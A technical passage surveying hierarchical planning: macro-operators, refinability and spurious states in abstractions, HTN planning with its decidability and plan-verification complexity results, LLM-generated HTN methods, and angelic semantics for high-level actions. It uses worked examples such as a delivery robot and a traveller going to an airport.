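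The program stores its macros in a table with one column for each subgoal and solves the puzzle by applying one macro from each column. This needs little storage. In the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, with one of its eight small cubes held still, the next small cube can be in 7 places and 3 orientations, or 21 arrangements. The next five have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 arrangements, and the last is then determined. The puzzle has 3,674,160 states, the product of these numbers, but the table needs at most one macro for each arrangement in each column, or 81 in total.

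A macro has only one expansion, so someone who knows the definition of "fetch and deliver" and approves it has approved exactly four steps. High-level actions in hierarchical task networks, by contrast, can have several expansions. But even with a macro, someone who has seen only its preconditions and effects may miss what happens in between. For example, Korf's macros may disturb the solved part of the cube before restoring it.

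### Trivial, weak and strong refinability

In their 2012 framework, Bäckström and Jonsson compare such methods by looking at the states that an abstract plan passes through. Each abstract state matches one or more concrete states. They define three degrees of refinability:

- A plan is *trivially refinable* if the planner can get from some concrete state matching the first abstract state to some concrete state matching the last. It may take a completely different route.
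- It is *weakly refinable* if there is a chain of concrete states, one for each abstract state in order, and the planner can get from each to the next.
- It is *strongly refinable* if, for each pair of successive abstract states, the planner can get from every concrete state matching the first to every concrete state matching the second.

If every abstract plan is strongly refinable, the planner can choose any matching states as intermediate goals and never has to reconsider them. If the plans are only weakly refinable, some choices may fail, and the planner may have to backtrack within the lower level.

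Bäckström and Jonsson prove that avoiding spurious states is enough to make every abstract plan weakly refinable, but that the reverse does not hold. The delivery problem shows the difference:

| Abstract level | States | What holds for every abstract plan |
|---|---|---|
| merges B and C | 12 | not even trivial refinability |
| leaves out the door | 12 | weak refinability, but there are spurious states |
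| leaves out the package | 6 | weak refinability and no spurious states |
| merges A and B | 12 | strong refinability |

When the abstract level leaves out the door, the plans are weakly refinable even though the robot in A cannot carry out the delivery, because the definition requires a chain only from *some* matching concrete state. The abstract starting state matches two concrete ones, one with the door open and one with it shut, and the plan works from the first. Bäckström and Jonsson's refinement procedure also chooses its starting state freely from those that match. A real robot cannot choose its starting state, so a planner that has to start from a given state needs an abstraction without spurious states.

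If the abstract level leaves out the package, every abstract plan for moving the robot and opening the door works from any matching starting state, because these actions don't depend on the package. But not all of these plans are strongly refinable. If the package is shut in C and the robot walks from A to B, the planner cannot get the package to A, although the abstract level treats the package being in A and in C as the same. This abstraction is also useless for planning the delivery because it leaves out the goal.

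All three definitions concern the states along the abstract plan and do not restrict what happens between them. Zilles and Holte prove that ignoring the big disk in the two-disk Tower of Hanoi creates no spurious states. Every abstract plan is also strongly refinable, because the player can get from any arrangement of the disks to any other. Yet this hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property, because the small disk has to move more than once. The abstract plan "small disk to peg 3" therefore guarantees that the disk can get there, but not that it will go there directly.

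### Two versions of ABSTRIPS

Bäckström and Jonsson also applied their framework to two versions of ABSTRIPS. Sacerdoti's original removes low-level conditions only from preconditions, while Knoblock's version removes them everywhere. In the delivery problem, the original keeps all 24 states and lets the robot walk through a shut door. Knoblock's version leaves out the door, so only 12 states remain.

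This matches a distinction Helmert and Röger make in *AI Planning* between two ways to simplify a problem. A *relaxation* is a less constrained version of the problem, and an *abstraction* is a smaller one. In these terms, the original ABSTRIPS relaxes the problem and Knoblock's version abstracts it.

The two versions have almost identical definitions, but Bäckström and Jonsson found that their properties differ. In Knoblock's version, each concrete state matches exactly one abstract state. If the robot can reach the concrete state, the planner can reach the abstract one. In the original, a concrete state matches several abstract states, and the planner may be unable to reach some of them.

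Their counterexample can be restated with rooms and doors. Suppose the only action takes the robot from B through an open door into C and leaves the door open. If the door is a detail, the resulting concrete state matches two abstract states in the original ABSTRIPS, one with the door open and one with it shut. The planner can't reach the second, because the only action leaves the door open. In Knoblock's version, the only matching abstract state is "robot in C", which the planner can reach.

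The two versions differ in whether the abstract level leaves out something possible. Both have the upward solution property. Both also accept the impossible delivery, so Knoblock's version is not safe from false plans.

### What spurious states cost

Planners also use abstraction without refining abstract plans. They can use the length of the shortest abstract plan as a heuristic, an estimate of how far a concrete state is from the goal, and search the most promising states first. Spurious states can create abstract shortcuts that make the estimates too low and the search less well directed. A planner that stores the estimates in a table also wastes memory on states that can never occur.

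Zilles and Holte measured both effects in a problem with seven blocks, four places on a table and 604,800 reachable states. Their abstraction ignored what was on top of blocks 1 to 4. It should have left 89,400 abstract states, but spurious ones raised the total to 1,310,720, more than twice the number of states in the original problem.

To see how such states arise, suppose block 4 is on block 5, and blocks 1, 2 and 3 are stacked on top of block 4. The planner cannot move block 4 onto block 3, because block 4 has other blocks on top of it. But the abstract level leaves out what is on top of either block, so the planner can apply the operator there. Afterwards, block 5 and the three empty places on the table are all clear, so blocks 1 to 4 would have to float in the air.

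Many programs remove some of these states by detecting pairs of facts that can never be true together. Zilles and Holte compared an automatic filter of this kind with more thorough ones:

| Filter | Spurious states left | Average estimated distance | Average nodes searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,221,320 | 7.10 | not given |
| automatic | 1,541 | 7.10 | 361,861 |
| automatic plus hand-written rules | 600 | 7.16 | 319,325 |
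| complete | 0 | 7.21 | 287,954 |

The automatic filter removed more than 99 percent of the spurious states and saved a great deal of memory. It did not improve the estimates, because the states that created the shortcuts were among the few that remained. Removing those as well reduced the search by about a fifth. The outcome varies between problems. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics* (2017) found cases in which the same kind of filter removed most of the harmful connections and made search substantially faster.

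### Why checking for spurious states is hard

A designer would prefer to check in advance that an abstraction has no spurious states. Zilles and Holte prove that this check is PSPACE-complete when the problem is given as a compact list of operators, as in STRIPS. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable using memory polynomial in the input size, and nobody knows an efficient method for any of them.

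The main step of the proof shows that the check is at least as hard as planning itself. Suppose we want to know whether a robot can get from state s to state s′:

1. Add a new state with two one-way exits, one to s and one to s′.
2. Merge the new state with s. The merged state now has a direct exit to s′.
3. Check for spurious states. If the robot could already get from s to s′, the exit makes nothing new reachable. If it could not, s′ is now reachable only at the abstract level, so it is spurious.

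A program that could quickly check any abstraction could therefore also quickly decide, for any planning problem, whether it has a solution. Fixing the starting state does not make the check easier. It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether just leaving out some of a problem's variables can produce a useful abstraction without spurious states.

If the designer can list every state and every step, checking a given abstraction takes polynomial time in the length of the list, but avoiding such a list is usually the reason for using abstraction. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) obtained similar results for their degrees of refinability in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search II*. With a compact description, testing for weak or strong refinability is PSPACE-complete. With a full list, strong refinability is easy to test, but testing for weak refinability is coNP-complete, so a fast test is unlikely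 to exist. Weak refinability is harder to test because the program has to consider whole abstract plans, of which there can be exponentially many. For strong refinability, it only has to compare which states are reachable from which.

### Abstractions that are safe by design

These results concern arbitrary abstractions. Zilles and Holte also give easily checked conditions that guarantee an abstraction has no spurious states. The basic condition is that the abstraction preserves preconditions, meaning that whenever an abstract operator can apply in an abstract state, the original operator can apply in every concrete state that matches that abstract state.

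On a Rubik's Cube, a planner can safely ignore all the corner pieces or all the edge pieces. Every twist moves pieces of both kinds, but where the corners go doesn't depend on where the edges are, and vice versa. Ignoring only some of the corners is risky, because a twist can move an ignored piece into a position the planner is still tracking.

In a sliding-tile puzzle, the planner can safely treat several numbered tiles as identical as long as it tracks the empty square. A tile can move only when it is next to that square, regardless of its number. Treating a tile as another empty square would generally create spurious states.

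The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Merging A and B in the delivery problem doesn't preserve preconditions, since the robot has to be in B to go through the door and the abstract level doesn't distinguish B from A. The merge is still safe because the robot can always walk to B.

Whether the condition applies also depends on how the designer describes the problem. In the usual description of the blocks problem, each fact states which block is on which, and each operator names the blocks it moves. Zilles and Holte instead described a state by the height of each stack and the blocks in it from bottom to top. Each operator moves the top block from one stack to another, and its preconditions concern only the heights. With this description, the planner can treat any of the blocks as identical without creating spurious states. It can complete every abstract plan, but someone who approves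 a plan that treats all the blocks as identical approves only how many blocks will end up in each stack, not which ones.

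## Hierarchical task networks: abstract steps with a fixed list of expansions

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, an abstract step can have several expansions, which the domain designer lists in advance, whereas a macro-operator gives it exactly one. The approach began in the 1970s with planners such as Sacerdoti's NOAH and Austin Tate's Nonlin, partly to bring AI planning closer to project-management scheduling. It had little theory until Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, gave exact definitions and worked out how hard such planning is.

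### Tasks and methods

A *primitive task* is an ordinary action with preconditions and effects. A *compound task*, such as "get to the airport", is an activity that the planner has to break down into subtasks. Each *method* names a compound task and lists the subtasks for one permitted way of breaking it down. These subtasks may be primitive or compound. A *task network* is a set of tasks with constraints on their order.

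The planner starts with a task network and repeatedly replaces a compound task with the subtasks of one of its methods. The subtasks inherit the ordering constraints of the task they replace. Once only primitive tasks remain, the planner looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints and every action's preconditions.

Suppose the Toronto traveller has to pick up a conference poster from a print shop in town. The task "attend the conference" has a single method with three subtasks: collect the poster, get to the airport, and fly to Sydney. The flight must come last, but the other two can come in either order. "Get to the airport" has two methods. She can take a taxi, or she can buy a bus ticket in town and then ride the bus. The ordering constraints allow five sequences, of which she can carry out three:

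| Method | Sequence | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| taxi | collect poster, take taxi, fly | yes |
| taxi | take taxi, collect poster, fly | no, she has left town |
| bus | collect poster, buy ticket, ride bus, fly | yes |
| bus | buy ticket, collect poster, ride bus, fly | yes |
| bus | buy ticket, ride bus, collect poster, fly | no, she has left town |

The abstract plan can therefore be refined into exactly three concrete plans. In one of them, she collects the poster between the two steps of the bus method, which is allowed because a method's steps don't have to be consecutive.

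In Erol and colleagues' version, a task network's constraints can also require a fact to hold just before a task, just after it, or for the whole time between two tasks. A designer could use the last kind to keep a door closed from when the robot shuts it until the robot's last task, which ABSTRIPS could not guarantee.

### What the methods rule out

Suppose the traveller could also drive to the airport in a neighbour's car. A planner that drops preconditions might start from the abstract plan "collect poster, fly" and fill the gap before the flight with any actions that get her to the airport. It could choose the car, or send her to the airport, back to town and to the airport again. An HTN planner can do neither, because no method contains those steps. A sequence of actions that achieves the goal is still not a solution unless the methods generate it.

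Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who has no driving licence and is considering driving to New York. A STRIPS-style planner might have her learn to drive first. If she finds that unacceptable, she can write the driving method so that it applies only when she already has a licence. Compound tasks can also express requirements that a goal cannot. For example, buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but does not carry out the task of building one.

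Someone who knows the methods and approves "attend the conference" has thus approved three plans and no others. This is a constraint guarantee but not an existence guarantee. If there are no taxis and the buses are on strike, the problem has no solution, even when a neighbour's car is available, because no method uses it.

Methods can also be so permissive that they exclude nothing. Erol and colleagues show how to translate any STRIPS problem into an HTN problem with a single compound task. For each action, one method performs the action and then repeats the compound task, and a final method ends the sequence. Together these methods generate every executable sequence of actions, so only the goal narrows the choice, and approving the task rules out no more than approving the goal. The example also shows that a short list of recursive methods can admit infinitely many plans.

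### Letting the planner insert steps

In a variant called *task insertion*, the planner may add actions that do not come from any method. Alford, Bercher and Aha explain in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that this lets the designer specify only part of the hierarchy and leave the planner to supply the missing steps.

Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, describe ordinary HTN planning as specifying what must not be in a plan, and planning with insertion as specifying what has to be in it. With insertion, the traveller must still collect the poster, fly, and either take a taxi or buy a ticket and ride the bus. Driving the neighbour's car straight to her flight is still not a solution, but she may drive it to the airport, return to town and then take a taxi. The two impossible sequences in the table also become possible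 once the planner inserts the missing trips. For example, she can take a taxi to the airport, return to town for the poster and take a second taxi.

She can go back and forth any number of times, so the abstract plan can now be refined into infinitely many concrete plans. It still guarantees that she will collect the poster, but anyone who approved it to keep her from driving can no longer rely on it for that.

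In exchange, planning becomes *decidable*, meaning that a program can always determine in a finite time whether a solution exists. Geier and Bercher prove that if there is a solution, there is one with at most this many steps:

b^c · (2^v + 1)

Here b is the number of tasks in the largest method, c is the number of compound tasks, and v is the number of facts that can be true or false. In the traveller's problem, b is 3 and c is 2. The five facts are that she is in town, that she is at the airport, that she is in Sydney, that she has the poster, and that she has a ticket. The limit is 3² × (2⁵ + 1) = 297 steps, so a planner that has checked every sequence up to that length can stop.

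The limit exists because a planner that can insert actions doesn't have to apply methods in a loop. It can skip the loop and insert whichever of the loop's actions are still needed. It can also drop inserted actions that only lead back to an earlier state.

### Why ordinary HTN planning is undecidable

Without insertion, there is no general limit of this kind. Erol and colleagues prove that no program can decide for every HTN problem whether it has a solution, even though the number of possible states is finite. In STRIPS planning, if a plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can remove the steps in between, so it has to examine only a finite number of plans. An HTN planner cannot do this, because the methods may require those steps.

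The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of letters by replacing one symbol with others. Methods work in the same way, with compound tasks as the symbols and primitive tasks as the letters. Erol and colleagues take two grammars and turn each into a compound task. The planner has to carry out both tasks, interleaving their actions:

1. An action from the first grammar writes a letter and passes the turn to the second.
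2. An action from the second grammar can run only if it reads that same letter. It then passes the turn back.
3. The plan may end only after the second grammar has read the last letter.

A plan therefore exists exactly when some string belongs to both grammars. No program can decide in general whether two grammars have a string in common, so none can decide whether these HTN problems have a solution. A planner that systematically tries all expansions will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none exists.

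Some restrictions make the problem decidable. One is to forbid recursion, so that every task expands only into tasks at lower levels. The traveller's methods contain no recursion, so a planner can try them all. Erol and colleagues see the same structure in manufacturing, where workers make the components before they assemble the product. Another restriction is to put all the tasks in a strict order, which prevents interleaving.

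### Checking an executed plan against an approved one

Suppose a person approves an abstract plan and later receives a log of the actions taken. For a STRIPS plan, a program can check the log by simulating the actions and testing whether they reach the goal. For an HTN plan, it must also find a way to derive the log from the abstract plan by applying the methods. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) prove in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this check is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The result holds even when the actions have no preconditions or effects, the methods are not recursive and there are only two rounds of expansion. Allowing task insertion does not make the check easier.

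The difficulty is in working out which task each action belongs to. Behnke and his co-authors show this by turning a known hard problem about graphs into a log and an abstract plan. Their example can be retold with security cameras. A building has five junctions connected by six corridors, and the question is whether cameras at three junctions can watch every corridor. The log contains one kind of action for each junction, six times each, which makes 30 actions. The abstract plan contains:

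- six corridor tasks, each of which expands into one action for the junction at either end of that corridor
- two exclusion tasks, each of which expands into six actions for a single junction
- twelve filler tasks, each of which expands into one action for any junction

The exclusion tasks use up all the actions for two of the junctions, so the corridor tasks must use actions for the other three. The log fits the plan only if those three junctions cover all the corridors. A checker that could quickly match any log to any plan could therefore quickly solve every camera problem.

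Most real logs are easier to check. If every method puts its subtasks in a strict order, checking resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar and takes polynomial time. The check is also fast if the software records which task each action came from and which methods it used, because the checker then only has to confirm the record. The person does not have to trust the record, since one that does not fit the methods will fail the check. Recording only the methods may not be enough to make the check fast, because Behnke and his co-authors show that matching the actions is itself NP-complete when plans are partially ordered and contain many actions with the same name.

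Checking during execution can be harder still. To stop an agent as soon as it departs from the approved plan, a monitor must determine whether the actions so far could be the beginning of a permitted plan. This includes the question of whether any plan exists, so it is undecidable in general. The monitor may be able to confirm that a permitted continuation exists, but may never be able to rule one out. The need for reliable monitoring is therefore a reason to avoid recursive methods or to require a strict order.

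These results assume that the checker has a full list of methods for specific objects. Designers usually write methods with variables, such as "drive truck t from x to y", and one such method can stand for a huge number of specific ones. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) show in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that checking with this compact description is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask. If some methods have none, it is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Requiring a strict order no longer helps. The paper also reports that every method had at least one subtask in 19 of the 35 domains in a 2023 planning competition, so the PSPACE result applies to many problems that researchers use.

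They also stress that without checking, users have to trust that the planner's program contains no mistakes. With a separate checker, someone who has approved an abstract plan no longer has to trust the planner, but still has to trust the methods.

### Compound tasks as mere names

In the standard formalism, a compound task is only a name. Erol and colleagues explain that its effect depends on which methods the planner chooses and on how their steps interleave with other tasks. "Get to the airport" could have a method that ends at the railway station, and nothing in the formalism would mark this as a mistake. The planner would detect the mistake only when the flight's precondition failed. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, surveys variants that give compound tasks preconditions and effects, partly so that designers can check whether each method does what its task should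 do. Angelic semantics, developed later, describes the range of outcomes a high-level action can have.

The methods also take a lot of work to write. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) calls the need for a complete and correct set of methods a major obstacle to using HTN planning. If a method is missing, the planner may fail on a problem that the available actions could solve.

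### Methods written by language models

One response is to query a language model for the missing method, as *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) does whenever it cannot expand a compound task. In the paper's example, the planner has to send a package to another city by truck, plane and truck, but has no method for the flight. It gives ChatGPT the current state, the available actions and a description of what the flight should achieve, and ChatGPT returns a sequence of actions.

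The sequence may be wrong, so ChatHTN adds a *verifier task* after it. This action changes nothing and can run only if the compound task's stated effects hold; otherwise, the planner rejects the expansion. Muñoz-Avila and his co-authors were surprised to find that they needed verifier tasks after their own methods too. These methods had always produced correct plans by themselves, but sometimes failed when combined with ChatGPT's expansions.

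ChatHTN's plans are guaranteed to achieve the stated effects of their tasks, but this restricts them much less than a fixed list of methods would. Suppose the traveller's planner had no method for getting to the airport. ChatGPT could suggest taking the neighbour's car, and the verifier task would accept it because it gets her to the airport. The list of permitted expansions can therefore grow after someone has approved the abstract plan, and the stated effects rule out only what their author thought to exclude.

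Xu and Muñoz-Avila's 2025 system goes further by turning each successful expansion into a general method the planner can reuse. It finds the method's preconditions by *goal regression*, working backwards from the effect. At each action, it removes the conditions the action supplies and adds the ones the action needs. For the bus, the effect is "at the airport". Before the ride, the traveller must be in town with a ticket. Before she buys the ticket, she only has to be in town, so being in town becomes the method's precondition.

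In tests, the planner queried ChatGPT less often with learning than without it, and solved at least as many problems. But the learned methods were only fixed sequences of actions, so a method learned from rescuing two survivors could not be used to rescue three. The planner also often failed when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan. These experiments used GPT-4-turbo, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

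A more recent version allows generated expansions to contain compound tasks. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, found that an expansion could look right for its own task and still lead to a dead end later. The planner then had to backtrack one step at a time, querying the language model again at each. With a limit of 30 queries, it failed on the medium and large problems in two of four domains.

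An improved version of the system learns methods before it attempts the real problems. A language model solves small practice problems and marks which actions carry out which task. The system runs each solution to check it, then learns methods for the simplest tasks first and works up to the top-level task. Methods learned from problems with about 54 facts also worked on problems with more than 2,000 facts. In the two simpler domains, this preparation used more computation than it saved.

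Learning methods in advance also lets a person read them before approving any plan that relies on them. The system still queries the language model for new methods in cases it has not learned, so a person may not be able to read every method in advance. When it had learned from practice problems chosen by an expert, it made no such queries during the tests.

A language model can also write the entire planning model, including the actions. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,270 problems described in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, produced 461 planning models that a planner could load when it wrote ordinary action descriptions, but only 30 when it also had to write methods. The English descriptions did not include a hierarchy, so Gemini had to invent one.

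Better language models can reduce such errors, but Puerta-Merino and colleagues also describe a problem that is harder to remove. A planner can load a planning model and find a plan even though the model describes the wrong task. In their example, a method for moving a block to the table omits the step that lifts it off the block below. Comparing the plan with a known correct one does not show whether the model is correct, because a sound model may lead to a different plan and a faulty one may produce the same plan. Checking a log against faulty methods would not reveal the mistake either, so someone still has to judge whether the methods express what people want.

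Language models can speed up HTN planning without changing the methods. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine models write heuristics to guide the search. On seven standard domains, a setup using these heuristics, chosen in advance, solved more problems than either of two general-purpose heuristics in the same planner. A bad heuristic can slow the planner or lead it to a poor plan, but it cannot make the planner return a plan that the methods exclude.

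## Angelic semantics: describing what a high-level action can achieve

An HTN planner cannot tell whether a compound task will lead to the goal until it has expanded the task, because the task is only a name. This is a serious limitation for long plans. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. A planner would save most of its work if it could check a plan with steps like "write a paper" before considering any keystrokes.

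To do that, it needs a correct description of what each high-level action can achieve. In *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007) observed that most of the planning literature did not cover how to write one, and proposed a definition.

A single STRIPS-style list of preconditions and effects can misdescribe a high-level action that can be carried out in different ways. Simi (2017), in *AI Fundamentals*, illustrates this with a trip to San Francisco airport. The traveller can drive or take a taxi, but only the taxi requires money. If the designer makes money a precondition of "go to the airport", the planner will reject the action for a driver without cash. If the designer leaves it out, the planner will accept the action for someone with neither cash nor a car. The effects are also hard to list, since taking a taxi uses up the fare and driving leaves a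 car at the airport.

### Reachable sets

Marthi et al. describe a high-level action by all the states it could lead to. An *implementation* of a high-level action is a sequence of concrete actions that its methods can produce. The *reachable set* of action h in state s, written REACH(s, h), contains every state in which an implementation of h starting from s can end.

Suppose a traveller has $50, and "travel to the airport" has two methods. The bus costs $5 and arrives at 11:00, and the taxi costs $40 and arrives at 10:00. If the state records only her money and the time, the reachable set has two members:

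REACH(home, travel) = { ($45, 11:00), ($10, 10:00) }

A high-level plan achieves a goal if its reachable set contains at least one state that satisfies the goal. If she has to arrive by 10:30, the taxi's outcome qualifies, so the plan succeeds. If she has to arrive by 9:30, neither outcome qualifies, so the planner can rule out every implementation.

For a sequence of two actions, the planner applies the second action to every state the first can lead to and collects the results:

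REACH(s, [h1, h2]) = the union of REACH(s′, h2) over all s′ in REACH(s, h1)

Suppose the traveller also wants breakfast at the airport. A café meal costs $15 and takes 30 minutes, and a snack from a machine costs $3 and takes 5 minutes.

| State on arrival | Breakfast | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| $45, 11:00 (bus) | café | $30, 11:30 |
| $45, 11:00 (bus) | machine | $42, 11:05 |
| $10, 10:00 (taxi) | café | impossible, too expensive |
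| $10, 10:00 (taxi) | machine | $7, 10:05 |

The reachable set of "travel, then have breakfast" therefore has three members. The two choices depend on each other, because she can eat at the café only if she came by bus. The soundness condition in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* excludes this kind of dependence so that a planner can refine each step separately. Reachable sets allow it, so the planner has to consider breakfast when choosing the vehicle.

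### Angelic and demonic choice

A reachable set with several members looks like a description of uncertainty about the world. Here, though, the uncertainty comes from a decision that the planner has not made yet. Marthi and colleagues assume that the planning agent will eventually make it in its own best interest, and computer scientists call a choice of this kind *angelic*. If an adversary or the environment makes the choice, it is *demonic*, and the plan has to work whatever the outcome. With G as the set of goal states, the two readings lead to different tests:

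- angelic: REACH(s, plan) contains at least one member of G
- demonic: every member of REACH(s, plan) is in G

The plan to travel to the airport passes both tests if the traveller has to arrive by 11:30, but only the angelic test if she has to arrive by 10:30. The angelic test is the right one to use if she chooses the vehicle, and the demonic test is right if a travel agency sends whichever vehicle it likes. Someone who approves a plan and leaves the details to the planner may be more like the agency's customer.

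The agent's "best interest" covers only the goal it has been given. For the goal "arrive by 10:30", the planner will choose the taxi, and the traveller will reach the airport with $10. If the person who approved the plan assumed the traveller would have enough left for a proper meal, the angelic reading does not guarantee that, because the goal did not include the meal.

### Optimistic and pessimistic descriptions

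Planners can rarely work with exact reachable sets. A high-level action may have infinitely many implementations, especially if its methods are recursive. Simi's example is an action that moves a robot from one square of a grid to another. "Right, right, down" and "down, right, right" both implement it, as do any number of detours if the grid is open. If the state records only the robot's position, they all end in the same state. If it also records the battery level, each detour may end in a different state.

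Marthi and colleagues therefore use two approximations. An *optimistic* description, REACH+, may include states that the action cannot reach but must not omit any that it can. A *pessimistic* description, REACH−, may omit reachable states but must not include any others. The exact set lies between them:

REACH−(s, h) ⊆ REACH(s, h) ⊆ REACH+(s, h)

If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some implementation of the plan reaches the goal, so the planner can commit to the plan. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, no implementation reaches the goal, and the planner can discard the plan. If only the optimistic set contains a goal state, the planner has to refine the plan to find out whether any implementation works.

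How often the planner has to refine depends on how the designer writes the descriptions. Marthi and colleagues use a notation similar to STRIPS, and the simplest descriptions in this notation treat each fact separately. For the airport trip, a description might give the money left as $10 or $45 and the arrival time as 10:00 or 11:00, without connecting the two. Read optimistically, this description allows four combinations, including arriving at 10:00 with $45 left, which would require the taxi's speed at the bus's price.

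A pessimistic description in this form can include only one of the two real outcomes, because one with both would also include the impossible combinations. The designer might choose the taxi's outcome, $10 at 10:00.

| Goal | Optimistic set contains a goal state? | Pessimistic set contains a goal state? | Decision | Implementations that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrive by 10:30 | yes | yes | commit | taxi |
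| arrive by 9:30 | no | no | discard | none |
| arrive with at least $20 | yes | no | refine | bus |
| arrive by 10:30 with at least $20 | yes | no | refine | none |

The planner makes the same decision in the last two rows, although one goal is achievable and the other is not. It can distinguish the two cases only when it replaces the high-level action with the bus and the taxi, whose effects are specified exactly.

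With two methods, this takes two checks. But if a journey has ten legs, each with a cheap option and a fast one, the planner may have to check all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to establish that none is both cheap enough and fast enough. The designer could avoid the false combinations by listing the real outcomes, but the list for the whole journey might also have 1,024 entries. A description is therefore useful only if it is much shorter than the list of implementations and still precise about the facts that matter for the goal.

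Some planners use only optimistic descriptions. Hahsler's *Automated Planning* describes a typical implementation that finds a high-level plan with simplified, optimistic descriptions, then checks whether a working refinement exists and returns to the high level if none does. ABSTRIPS-type planners do much the same. In the delivery problem, leaving out the door overstated where the robot could go, and the planner could not confirm at that level that a plan would work. Optimistic descriptions are enough to discard plans, but a planner needs pessimistic ones to commit to a plan before refining it.

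### Why the refinement properties hold by definition

Under the angelic definition of a solution, every hierarchy has both the upward and the downward refinement properties. For the downward property, if the reachable set of a high-level plan contains a goal state g, then by definition some implementation of the plan ends in g. That implementation comes from one of the plan's immediate refinements, so g is also in the reachable set of that refinement. The same argument applies at each level down to a concrete plan.

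The upward property holds because every implementation of a refinement is also an implementation of the plan above it. If a refinement can reach g, so can every plan above it, up to the top-level action.

Bacchus and Yang had to test whether a hierarchy had the downward refinement property, which most lacked. The angelic definition differs from theirs in what counts as an abstract solution. In their framework, a route through a door that will not open is a solution at a level that ignores doors. The angelic definition excludes this route because its reachable set contains no state beyond the door.

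This shifts the difficulty to finding the reachable sets. Even checking whether a reachable set contains a goal state can be as hard as solving a STRIPS problem. Erol and colleagues translate STRIPS problems into HTN problems using a single compound task whose methods generate every executable sequence of actions, so the task's reachable set contains a goal state exactly when the original problem has a solution.

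The guarantees also depend on the descriptions being true. Suppose roadworks delay the taxi's arrival until 10:50, but the pessimistic description still lists 10:00. The planner will commit to a plan that cannot meet the 10:30 deadline. An error in the optimistic description can instead make the planner reject a plan that would work. Suppose the bus company adds an express service that arrives at 10:15 for the same $5 fare, so the traveller can arrive by 10:30 with at least $20 left. If the optimistic description still lists only the two old outcomes, $45 at 11:00 and $10 at 10:00, the planner will discard the plan without looking for the express.

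Even when the descriptions are true, the downward property guarantees only that some refinement works. The bus is still a permitted way to travel to the airport, although it cannot meet the 10:30 deadline.

### Searching with the two descriptions

Marthi and colleagues gave a planning algorithm that is sound and complete, meaning that the plans it returns always work and that it finds one if the hierarchy contains one. A textbook version, which Simi outlines, keeps a queue of plans that begins with only the top-level action:

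1. Take the plan from the queue that has undergone the fewest refinements.
2. If its optimistic set contains no goal state, discard it.
3. If it contains only concrete actions, return it.
4. If its pessimistic set contains a goal state, commit to it and drop all the other plans.
5. Otherwise, choose one of its high-level actions, replace it with each of its refinements in turn, and add the resulting plans to the queue.

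After committing to a plan, the planner picks a goal state that the plan can certainly reach and works backwards. It looks for an intermediate state that the earlier actions can certainly reach and from which the last action can certainly reach that goal state. The last action then becomes a separate planning problem with a known start and end. The planner repeats this for each earlier action, which divides the whole plan into separate problems.

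Suppose the traveller wants to finish breakfast by 10:15, and the planner has exact descriptions. Of the three final states, only $7 at 10:05 satisfies the goal. The planner commits and works out that breakfast can end in that state only if it starts with $10 at 10:00. It now has two independent problems. The first is getting from home to the airport with $10 at 10:00, which the taxi solves. The second is getting from there to $7 at 10:05, which the machine solves.

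Each of these problems begins with a single high-level action that the planner has already shown can succeed. Without a safeguard, the planner would commit to that action again, recreate the same problem and never finish. It therefore commits only if the plan has made progress since the start of the current problem, and otherwise refines the action.

Simi's slides include a formula for the number of ways to expand a top-level action into a concrete plan. If the plan has d steps and each method has k steps, the expansion involves (d − 1)/(k − 1) high-level actions. With r methods for each, there are r^((d−1)/(k−1)) possible expansions. A plan of 81 steps built from three-step methods involves 40 high-level actions, so with two methods for each there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible expansions. If the descriptions are exact, the planner can choose a method for each high-level action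 before it expands the next level, so it checks only two methods for each of the 40 actions, or 80 in total. With loose descriptions, the number of checks can rise towards 1.1 trillion.

### Adding costs

The 2007 semantics can show that a plan works but not whether a better one exists. *Angelic Hierarchical Planning* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2008) added costs to the descriptions. The optimistic description also gives a lower bound on the cost of reaching a state, and the pessimistic one an upper bound. If one high-level plan costs at most $20 and another at least $30, the planner can discard the second without refining either.

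The paper's algorithm, Angelic Hierarchical A* (AHA*), always continues with the plan that has the smallest lower bound on cost. When that plan is concrete, its cost is exact and no other plan in the queue can cost less. The paper also introduced an algorithm for agents that have to act before they finish planning. Because high-level plans are much shorter than concrete ones, such an agent can look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

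When a plan contains several high-level actions, AHA* may have to consider every combination of their refinements. With three actions and ten refinements each, there are 1,000 combinations. *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning* (Wolfe, Marthi and Russell) addresses this with a planner called DASH-A*. Once the states between the actions are fixed, DASH-A* can plan each action separately, which leaves 30 refinements to consider. It also ignores irrelevant facts, so it can reuse a plan for grasping one object when only the positions of other objects have changed.

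Wolfe and colleagues compared the two with LAMA, a planner without a hierarchy, and SAHTN, a hierarchical planner that divides problems in a similar way but has no cost bounds. They used three kinds of problem:

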